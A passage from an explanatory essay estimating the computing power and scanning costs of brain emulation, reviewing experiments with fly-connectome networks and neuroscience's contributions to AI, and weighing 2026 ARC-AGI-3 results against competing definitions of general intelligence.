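The method also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and at 1 to 100 FLOP each it would need 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times the original estimate, a bigger change than any of the three inputs can make. Programs can often avoid the extra work. If a synapse's effect fades at a fixed rate, for example, the program can calculate all the fading at once when the next spike arrives. But this doesn't work if chemistry in the synapse keeps reacting to its surroundings between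 spikes.

The program must also work out when each neuron fires. A simple spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, with one compartment per neuron, take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Neurons can take as much computation as synapses, even though synapses outnumber them at least a thousand to one, because the program updates every neuron at every step.

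Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stresses that the science is far from settled. He estimates how much computing power would be enough, which may be much more than the minimum. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in the area. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

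The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar answer by a different method. He estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. His estimate is weak support, since the retina does only the first stage of vision and may be a poor guide to the cortex.

### From spikes down to single molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at many levels of detail. To simulate individual molecules, they assumed 10²⁵ molecules, 1,000 FLOP to update each one, and 10¹⁵ updates a second, which makes 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

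| What the program tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spikes arriving at synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith |
| Spiking neurons and synapses, every millisecond | 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Electrical activity in 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| About 100 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | Sandberg and Bostrom |

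These figures are rough. Carlsmith notes that the 10¹⁸ in the second row doesn't fit the method used for the rest of the table. With 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP each and 1,000 steps a second, it should be 10¹⁹, but a factor of ten is small compared with the gap between the rows. The supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Two or three such machines could provide 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but simulating individual molecules would take more than 10²⁵ machines.

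The brain's energy use is a reason to doubt that thinking depends on so much detail. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase roughly 10²² bits a second. If the brain has to erase information as it computes, as ordinary computers do, nearly all of the 10⁴³ FLOP/s would go to simulating details that don't affect the result. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive.

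In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the right level of detail lay somewhere between a spiking network and a model of the cell's chemicals, which needs ten million times as much computing power. The participants were more likely than most people to think that emulation is feasible.

Experiments haven't narrowed the range much, because researchers can't yet measure the full pattern of inputs reaching a neuron's branches in a living animal. They also don't know what most circuits do, so they can't check whether a simplified model does the same thing. In the few cases where they do know, the evidence is mixed. A neuron that helps locusts dodge approaching objects seems to use complicated electrical processes to take logarithms, add and multiply, all of which a program could do directly. In crabs and their relatives, a circuit of about 30 neurons drives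 the rhythmic movements of the stomach, and models with one compartment per neuron reproduce the rhythms. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biology also ensures smooth transitions between modes, which most models fail to capture. A model that reproduces the rhythms may therefore still be too simple.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest starting with the most detailed possible model of a small system and simplifying it until its behaviour noticeably changes. The plan is sensible, but it will give the wrong answer if the detailed model leaves out something important.

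### Is one neuron as complicated as a deep network?

Carlsmith thinks processing in dendrites, the branches that point-neuron models leave out, is probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computing power it takes to work out when neurons fire.

Simulating the computation in a neuron's dendrites need not take much more computing power. Carlsmith gives the example of a point neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as a threshold. If the function takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs instead arrive on ten dendritic branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function, and the cell body combines the ten results in the same way. The total is then 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. The increase would be far larger for a program that otherwise does arithmetic only when spikes arrive, because it might have to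 recalculate every branch at every step.

A 2021 study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London suggests that real branches are much harder to imitate than this. They fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of large neuron in the cortex. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output to the millisecond. The network that did this well had seven layers of 128 channels each. By Carlsmith's count, it needs about nine million multiply-and-add steps to predict one millisecond, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times the figure Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

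Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, whose effect on the cell depends on the local voltage. When Beniaguev, Segev and London removed the receptor's effect from the detailed model, a network with just one hidden layer was enough to reproduce the model's output.

The seven-layer network captured about 95% of the variation in the model cell's voltage. It would score a millisecond with a spike higher than one without about 99% of the time. It could still predict many false spikes, because neurons are silent in most milliseconds. If a cell fires once a second, false alarms in 1% of the silent milliseconds would produce about ten false spikes for each real one.

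There are several reasons to think 2 × 10²¹ is too high. Beniaguev, Segev and London say a smaller network might do as well, and the brain may not depend on the exact timing of every spike. Most of the brain's neurons are the cerebellum's granule cells, which have far fewer inputs than a pyramidal cell. Counting only the roughly 20 billion neurons in the cortex would reduce the total to 4 × 10²⁰, which is still enormous. On the other hand, the network imitated a model of a neuron, and a living neuron might be more complicated.

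Even if neurons are very hard to predict, they may not be doing very powerful computation. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's calculations. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing neurons more directly, by teaching a living neuron a task that their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single cell could learn this, it would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons.

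### Glial cells, chemical signals and learning

The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons. Glial cells support and insulate neurons, but some seem to process information too. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's actions aren't working, then prompt it to behave differently. Carlsmith doubts that including glia would add much to the total. If simulating a glial cell took as much computing power as simulating a neuron, including glia would less than double the total, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

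Neuromodulators are chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. Many of them drift through the tissue and take seconds or longer to act, so a program could update their levels rarely and use one value for many cells. Some are also released rarely. For example, a nerve ending may fire about 400 times for each packet of the hormone oxytocin it releases.

Gap junctions could each take more computing power than ordinary synapses, because current can flow through them all the time and a program might have to update them every millisecond. A synapse that receives one spike a second needs only one update a second, compared with 1,000 for a gap junction. At those rates, gap junctions would account for most of the updates unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer than synapses.

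The computation needed for plasticity is harder to estimate because nobody knows all the brain's learning rules. A simple rule might take three to five FLOP each time a synapse changes, while the standard training method in AI roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which keeps the total within his original range. The total would be much higher if the program had to continually update many molecules in each synapse.

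Some essential signals take little computing power to simulate, such as the drifting molecules in the worm *C. elegans*. But before adding these molecules to a model, someone would have to measure where they go and what they do.

### Copying one person's brain

Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to match what a brain can do. Any program that did all the same tasks would meet his standard, even if it worked differently and had no particular person's memories. Copying a particular person would also require data on the wiring and synapse strengths of that person's brain, which a faster computer can't supply.

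Storing the synapse strengths would be fairly easy. At 4 bytes each, 10¹⁵ synapses would take 4 petabytes, which would fit on about 130 hard drives of 30 terabytes. Four bytes is generous for a strength. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 26 levels, and a single byte can represent 256 levels. But the stored data must also include which neurons each synapse connects. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes per connection, 4 for the wiring and 4 for the synapse's changing state, for a total of 8 petabytes.

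Running the simulation is more demanding, because the data has to be in memory that the processors can reach quickly. A current AI chip can do around 10¹⁵ low-precision FLOP/s, so one chip could in principle provide all the arithmetic in Carlsmith's central estimate. But if each chip had 200 gigabytes of memory, holding 4 petabytes would take 20,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise identify memory and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain.

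In 2005, Izhikevich got around the memory problem by having his program regenerate the wiring whenever it was needed instead of storing it. This let him simulate 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on only 27 processors, though simulating one second took 50 days. The method can't work for a real person's brain, because no short rule would regenerate all of that person's connections.

### What would the scan cost?

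The images from a scan take up far more space than the wiring that researchers extract from them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that an electron-microscope scan of a whole human brain would take about 10²¹ bytes, 250,000 times the 4 petabytes of synapse strengths. A laboratory could delete the images after tracing the wiring, but it could then never check them for a feature that later turned out to matter.

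Wellcome, a British medical charity, has published a report on how to map a whole mouse brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives its 2023 estimates:

- Imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years.
- Checking and correcting the software's tracing by hand would cost a further $7–21 billion.

A human brain has about 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. If the cost of imaging rose in proportion, imaging a human brain would cost $600–900 billion, and finishing in five years would take 60,000 microscopes. Checking the tracing at the same cost per neuron as for a mouse would take roughly $9–26 trillion. Nobody would attempt the project at those prices, so it depends on much cheaper methods.

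The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows it heading towards about $1 by 2030. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost about $70 million and a human one about $86 billion. But mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated in shape than a fish larva's, which makes the tracing harder to check, so $1 for a human neuron by 2030 looks very optimistic.

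Most of the savings would have to come from the checking. One promising method gives each neuron its own combination of molecular labels, so that software can match up the pieces of a cell even where it failed to trace the connection between them. Another, expansion microscopy, makes the tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. It can also label proteins that electron microscopes miss.

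In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold back large simulations. Their more optimistic forecast was that $1 million would buy enough computing power for a spiking-network emulation by 2019, and their more cautious forecast was 2042. At the chip prices Carlsmith quotes, $1 million bought about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2020, a hundredth of what Sandberg and Bostrom thought such an emulation needed. Even so, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

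### What a dead brain doesn't reveal

An electron microscope shows the size of a synapse, which is a useful clue to its strength, but the strength also depends on things that are hard to see in a still image. For example, when a spike arrives, the chance that a release site lets out any neurotransmitter can be below 10% at one synapse and above 90% at another. If two synapses looked the same but differed that much, one would have at least nine times the average effect of the other.

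A synapse's strength also changes from moment to moment. Some synapses weaken when spikes arrive in quick succession, while others temporarily strengthen. To measure this, researchers have to send several spikes through a living synapse and compare the responses. An emulation built from a scan would also need the right learning rules. Without them, it might remember the person's past but fail to form new memories properly.

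The loss of the brain's electrical activity at death may matter less. In some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until their brains show no measurable electrical activity, and the patients generally wake up with their old memories. Long-term memories must therefore depend mostly on lasting physical changes. If preservation keeps those changes intact and researchers learn to read them, a dead brain could provide the necessary information.

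Nobody has shown that they can decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain. Carboncopies, a group that promotes research on brain emulation, is helping to run a campaign with an eventual $100,000 prize for the first team to do so. In a suitable test, researchers might train an animal on one of several tasks and ask another team to identify the task from the scan alone. Success would be much better evidence for emulation than another large wiring diagram, because it would show that researchers could interpret the wiring.

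### How does the brain compare with an AI training run?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would need 5 × 10¹¹ seconds to do that much arithmetic, or about 16,000 years. The answer changes enormously with the estimate for the brain:

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Time to match Grok 4's training |
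| --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 1.6 million years |
| 10¹⁵ | 16,000 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 160 years |
| 2 × 10²¹ (a seven-layer network for every neuron) | 3 days |

Anywhere in Carlsmith's main range, xAI used more arithmetic to train Grok 4 than a human brain would do in a lifetime. If that range is right, a lack of arithmetic probably doesn't explain why a person can learn something that Grok 4 could not. Differences in the learning method, the data or the starting point would be more likely explanations. This conclusion fails if simulating every neuron really takes a seven-layer network.

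The comparison doesn't show that Grok 4 learned as much as 500 people do in their first 30 years. It counts only arithmetic, and a computer could use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to multiply random numbers without learning anything. The figure of 16,000 years also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain a structure that helps babies learn quickly.

Training a system usually takes far more computation than using it. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train but needs only 10¹⁰ to classify a picture. An emulation of an adult wouldn't need to repeat the person's upbringing, because the scan would supply what they had already learned. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running it for a year would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation xAI used to train Grok 4. A company with that much computing power could easily do the computation, but it would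 still lack the brain scan needed to build the emulation.

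## Does brain simulation lead to general intelligence?

Engineers who want a machine with general intelligence could copy a brain, but they also have options that don't depend on a brain scan. They could borrow some principles from neuroscience and build something quite different, or ignore neuroscience and treat the brain only as proof that general intelligence is possible.

Attempts to copy the brain have so far produced models with narrow abilities. Borrowing ideas from neuroscience has worked better, though the most important ideas AI has borrowed are decades old. Scale, data and engineering have contributed far more to the most capable AI systems of 2026 than any recent discovery about the brain has.

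### A brain model that performs tasks

Adding neurons or biological detail will not by itself make a network do anything useful. Blue Brain's model of rat cortex reproduced several laboratory experiments, but its builders never showed that it could recognise a digit or remember a list. By 2012, other groups had reported simulations with a billion and 100 billion neurons, but none of these simulations had shown a variety of behaviours.

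Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, started from behaviour instead. Their model, Spaun, has about 2.5 million spiking neurons, organised into parts that correspond to areas of the human brain. It sees small images of characters and answers by writing with a simulated arm. It can do eight tasks:

- copy a handwritten digit in the same style
- recognise a digit
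- learn by trial and error which of three choices pays best
- repeat a list of digits
- count on from a given number
- answer questions about a list, such as which digit came second
- work out a rule from examples (0 0 7 4 becomes 7 4) and apply it to a new case
- complete a number pattern like those in a common intelligence test

A code at the start tells Spaun which task to do, and it can switch between tasks in any order without anyone adjusting it.

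To remember a list, the model turns the image of a 2 into a pattern of spikes that stands for "two". It then combines this with a pattern for the digit's position and adds the result to its memory. After seeing a 5 and then a 2, the memory holds

(FIVE ⊗ FIRST) + (TWO ⊗ SECOND)

where ⊗ is an operation that the network can approximately reverse. Reversing it with SECOND gives back a noisy version of TWO. Each extra digit adds more noise, so long lists are harder. Like people, Spaun remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. On a fast memory task, 17 of 22 human averages fell within the margin of error of the model's results.

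Spaun recognised 94% of handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. On the number patterns, it scored 88% after an adjustment to make the result comparable with human scores. People score 89% on the few problems in the human test that use the same kind of rule.

This is impressive for a network of spiking neurons, but it isn't really a success for copying the brain. Eliasmith and colleagues decided what each part should do and calculated synapse strengths that would make it do that, rather than taking the strengths from a connectome. Spaun therefore shows that brain-like parts can carry out a well-designed plan, but not that copying a brain's wiring would produce the same abilities without such a plan.

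Spaun also can't learn a completely new task, and its concepts are mostly limited to the digits 0 to 9. General intelligence includes learning new kinds of tasks, so designing another eighty tasks for Spaun by hand would not make it generally intelligent.

### Does a fly's wiring help a network learn?

Some researchers have recently tried an approach between copying a brain and designing one. They use a connectome to decide which units in an artificial network are connected, then train the network on a task. They also train networks with shuffled wiring to find out whether the real wiring helps.

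A good shuffle keeps the number of connections into and out of each unit but changes which units are connected. If A connects to B and C connects to D, the program might connect A to D and C to B. If the real network still does better than the shuffled one, something about its particular arrangement probably helps.

The most striking positive result comes from Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. They built a network from the nervous system of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons and about 25.6 million connections. They kept only the pattern of connections, gave each connection a random starting strength, and trained the network to add whole numbers with sums up to 100. On sums left out of training, the fly network averaged 92.8%, while networks with shuffled connections averaged 67.9%. If 38 + 45 was used in training,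 45 + 38 was left out of the test, so a network couldn't pass just by ignoring the order of the numbers.

In a separate language task, the network received signals on the fly's leg neurons, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement on another. It then had to match descriptions of two such events to the order in which they happened. The vocabulary had 100 words, and guessing would score about 17%. The fly wiring scored 61.6%, compared with 44.2% for the shuffled wiring.

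Cho and colleagues tested only one connectome and two artificial tasks, but their controls were fairly thorough. With one placement of the inputs and outputs, the fly network outperformed all 20 shuffled versions. But the advantage might come from a quite general feature, its many two-way connections. About 30% of connections in the fly network are matched by one running in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% after shuffling. If two-way connections explain most of the difference, engineers could add them to an ordinary network without copying a fly's brain.

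A network wired like a fly's brain has also controlled a simulated fly's body well. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, compared it with a network with shuffled wiring and a standard artificial network. In the sharpest turns they tested, the average error in the fly's direction was 8.3° with the real wiring, 13.6° with shuffled wiring and 13.9° with the standard network. But all three networks first learned by imitating another standard network that could already control the fly, so the real wiring wasn't necessary for walking, though it may have made learning easier.

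On visual tasks, networks with the fly's real wiring have sometimes done worse than networks with shuffled wiring. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, trained networks to tell circles from stars. The network with the fly's wiring was right 64% of the time, and networks with freely shuffled connections were right 70%. Free shuffling creates many long connections, which would take a lot of resources for a real fly to grow and maintain.

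When Correig-Fraga and colleagues removed connections from the shuffled networks until their total length matched the fly's, these networks still did better than the fly's wiring. The fly's wiring beat only shuffles that also preserved the mix of short and long connections. These results are less favourable than the paper's abstract, which says that the real wiring does better for the same amount of wiring. They suggest that fly brains make good use of short wires, but an AI company has little reason to accept the same limit.

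Unfair comparisons can also make real wiring look better than it is. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, began with a model of the fly's visual system in which the real wiring seemed to learn much faster than random wiring. But both networks had started with settings from a model already trained on the real wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same random settings, the advantage disappeared. This doesn't show that wiring makes no difference, because the networks trained for only five or ten steps, and even the stricter method of shuffling the wiring left at least two thirds of the connections unchanged.

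Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, studied the problem more systematically. Because a connectome leaves out properties such as how easily each cell fires, modellers often adjust these until the real wiring works, then test shuffled wiring with the same settings. To show how this can mislead, Liu reversed all the connections in a visual model, as if rotating it by 180°. With suitable settings, the reversed network would be almost as accurate as the original. With the original's settings, it did worse than a network with scrambled wiring in all 50 versions of the model. The comparison was therefore measuring how well the settings fitted the wiring rather than how good the wiring was.

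Tuning each network separately is fairer, but it can still mislead. In a model of the fly's odour-learning centre, the real wiring beat one type of shuffled wiring by about nine percentage points under this method, but lost by about nine when Liu allowed only settings consistent with known facts about the cells. At the settings that brain imaging suggests, the model with real wiring almost never learned the task. Real flies do learn odours, so the model must be missing something important.

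The circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing gave a clearer result. Liu tried 400 combinations of settings, and the real wiring could hold a direction in the dark in 42% of them, while fully shuffled wiring never could. But training may reduce this advantage. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes an earlier study by Yad, in which trained networks with the real wiring held a direction better than 24 of 30 shuffled ones. That wasn't enough to rule out chance, and all 30 shuffled networks did better than the real wiring in one test of tracking turns.

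The results so far suggest that real wiring can give a network a head start on some tasks, especially those close to what the circuit does in the animal. They are weak evidence that copying connectomes will lead to general intelligence. A shuffled fly brain is a useful scientific control, but an AI company would need to know how the fly network compares with the best network its engineers can design. Cho and colleagues did not compare their fly network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models.

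*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) investigates human brain wiring by using connectomes as fixed networks. Liu reports that the placement of strong and weak connections explained between 28% and 75% of the advantage reported for adult wiring. Newborn wiring kept an advantage, but an artificial network with the same broad "small-world" structure, in which a few steps link any two units, did equally well. This suggests that AI designers could borrow the small-world principle, which is much easier than copying a brain.

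### What did AI take from neuroscience?

The basic unit of modern AI descends from McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron of 1943. In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network of similar units whose connection strengths could change through learning. Backpropagation, the method that trains today's networks, came mostly from mathematics. It uses calculus to work out how much each connection contributed to an error. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains do anything similar.

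Researchers in image recognition borrowed more from the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that responded to edges at a particular angle in a particular place, and others that responded to the same angle over a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers of units modelled on these two types of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related design with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes.

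These networks use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. For example, a 3 × 3 pattern detector fits in 676 positions on a 28 × 28 image. Using separate weights for each position would require 6,084 weights, but convolution needs only nine. This sharing is one way the design departs from biology, because no known mechanism copies the strength of one synapse exactly to thousands of others elsewhere in the brain.

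Convolutional networks became dominant only after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a large one. Their error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The general design was more than 20 years old, but they had 1.2 million labelled images, two graphics processors and better training methods.

With reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, ideas have travelled in both directions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on theories of animal learning in the 1980s when they developed methods that learn from errors in predicted reward. In simplified form,

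error = reward now + reward expected from now on − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1. The first time, the juice is a surprise, so the error when it arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the light produces an error of 1 because it raises the expected reward from 0 to 1. The juice then produces no error (1 + 0 − 1 = 0), and if the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1.

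In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. They fire a burst for unexpected juice, later fire for the light instead, and pause when expected juice doesn't come. This was a great success for neuroscience, but AI researchers already had the algorithm, and they had drawn more on experiments on how animals behave than on recordings of neurons.

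The transformer is less closely based on the brain than any of these. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. It calculates how much each word should draw on every other word, and it runs efficiently on graphics processors because it can handle many words in parallel. Later progress came largely from training it better and on more data. In 2022, for example, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 70 billion weights that outperformed an earlier one with 280 billion, though it was no more brain-like. They used about the same amount of computation but more than four times as much text.

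### Would more neuroscience help?

Anthony Zador and colleagues, who proposed the embodied Turing test, think AI researchers still have a lot to learn from animals. A squirrel can judge a jump to a branch it has never seen before, and that kind of skill has proved much harder to automate than chess. Brains also learn from less data. A child might hear 100 million words by age 13, while Hoffmann's language model trained on roughly 10,000 times as many. A single AI chip can also use around 50 times as much power as a brain.

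Zador argued in 2019 that animals learn quickly partly because they are born with useful wiring. The human genome is too small to list every connection. Its three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, while recording which neurons connect at each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take hundreds of terabytes. Genes must therefore encode compact rules for building a brain. If researchers could discover these rules, they might be able to give AI the same head start.

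Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in a 2022 series on brain-like AI that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, learns from scratch during a person's life. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies innate drives such as hunger. On this view, engineers need the brain's learning algorithm and a substitute for its drives to build brain-like AI, but not anyone's connectome. The algorithm should be much simpler than an adult brain, just as the code for training a language model is much shorter than the list of weights it produces.

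Zador and Byrnes disagree about how much of the brain's useful structure is present at birth, but both think engineers should borrow principles from it. If Byrnes is right, a map of an adult's cortex would mostly record what that person had learned, and finding the learning rules would be far more valuable. The fly experiments can't settle the disagreement, because flies probably rely much more on innate wiring than people do.

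Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives a reason to expect less from such work. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly tried to build in their own understanding of how people think. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. A researcher who spends ten years adding a brain-like feature may find that a larger ordinary network has learned to do the same thing.

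This argument is stronger against hand-built knowledge than against learning algorithms. Sutton's own field grew partly out of research on animal learning, and a better algorithm from the brain would also benefit from more computing power. But the recent record favours him. Advocates of neuroscience could change that by taking a learning rule from the brain and showing that it beats the standard method with the same data and computing power, including in large networks. The evidence would be stronger still if the advantage grew with network size.

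### Can complete recordings explain a computer chip?

Researchers must find the brain's principles before they can borrow them. Many neuroscientists hope that larger datasets will help, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested their field's methods on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers and games consoles. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and used this map to build a simulation accurate enough to run old video games.

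Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They had data on the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, a level of detail that no neuroscientist has for a brain. They then applied common neuroscience methods, such as looking for cell types in the wiring, comparing the activity of different transistors and removing transistors one at a time.

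Removing a transistor made no difference to any game in 1,565 cases and stopped all three in 1,560. The other 385 transistors mattered for some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that one game needs and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong because only that game fails without it. The other methods also found patterns, but none revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

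The comparison is unfair to neuroscience in some ways. Parts of the brain are often specialised for particular jobs, but the chip's parts aren't specialised for particular games because it runs whatever program it is given. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that simpler programs that repeated one operation would have made the experiments more informative.

Neuroscientists can also do better when they start with a theory. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that a ring of neurons could keep track of the direction an animal is facing, with a bump of activity moving around the ring as the animal turns. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a bump in the fly's brain in 2015. This kind of success is a good reason to doubt that the chip study shows brains are impossible to understand.

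The chip was an easy case in other ways, though. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and Jonas and Kording could repeat any experiment as often as they liked. If standard methods fail on the chip even with perfect data, more data alone probably won't reveal how a brain thinks.

The study is more encouraging for copying the brain than for borrowing ideas from it. A working copy of the chip was built from its wiring map even though none of the neuroscience methods explained how the chip worked, which supports Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that an emulation doesn't require understanding the whole brain. But the people who built the simulation already knew what a transistor does, and no one has an equally reliable rule for every type of neuron and synapse.

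### General ability without a simulated brain

Meanwhile, language models have become much better at unfamiliar problems, but the leading ones did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that come with no instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model tested in March 2026 scored below 1%.

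By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it keep notes. An EconoTimes article on Astra's scores still listed the same result for that harness on 28 October 2026.

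| Model | Date in 2026 | Setup | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | Official | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Astra's score of 62.7% depends on how many actions it took, so it isn't the percentage of games it solved. The score for each level is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divided by the number the model took, then squared. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1% for that level. A model could therefore score about 63% by completing every level with 26% more actions than the person, or by matching the person on many levels and failing the rest.

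The setup also has a large effect on scores. In the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its earlier reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the company let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that such settings are acceptable if they are general-purpose and available to everyone, but that software built around the benchmark is not. This seems right, as people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he granted that different settings could make comparisons between companies uneven, but accepted this if companies clearly report their settings and costs.

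These models, none of which simulates a brain, can do much more than play simple games. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the game Pokémon FireRed.

### Is this general intelligence?

Some researchers thought AI had reached general intelligence years before these results. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models already had the most important parts of general intelligence, because a single model could discuss almost any topic and perform many tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. They compared these models to the first general-purpose electronic computers, which were slow and unreliable but still general. Their case is much stronger now than it was in 2023.

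In 2019, Chollet proposed a different standard, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. By this definition, a model that knows a great deal could still have little general intelligence. For example, The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game using software written for it but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore more relevant to his definition than success in an ordinary exam, but they may partly reflect practice. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored lower than its predecessor when one game combined rules in a less familiar way.

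OpenAI's definition counts a system as generally intelligent if it is highly autonomous and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes points out that neither of Astra's game scores shows this, and that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. Someone could accept that Astra is general in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense and still reasonably deny that it meets OpenAI's definition.

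If general intelligence means learning and solving problems across many kinds of task at about human level, the best AI systems now meet much of that description for tasks on a computer. It is less clear that they can learn as people do over months in a new job, and most of the evidence doesn't cover physical skills. Reasonable people can still disagree about whether these systems have general intelligence, but "yes" was much harder to defend in 2018, when Mauk's essay appeared.

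Progress in language models makes brain simulation look less likely as the route to general intelligence. Language models have gained broad abilities, while the best brain simulations still perform only a few narrow tasks. If language models stopped improving, simulation would become more attractive, but it would still face a shortage of measurements and learning rules.

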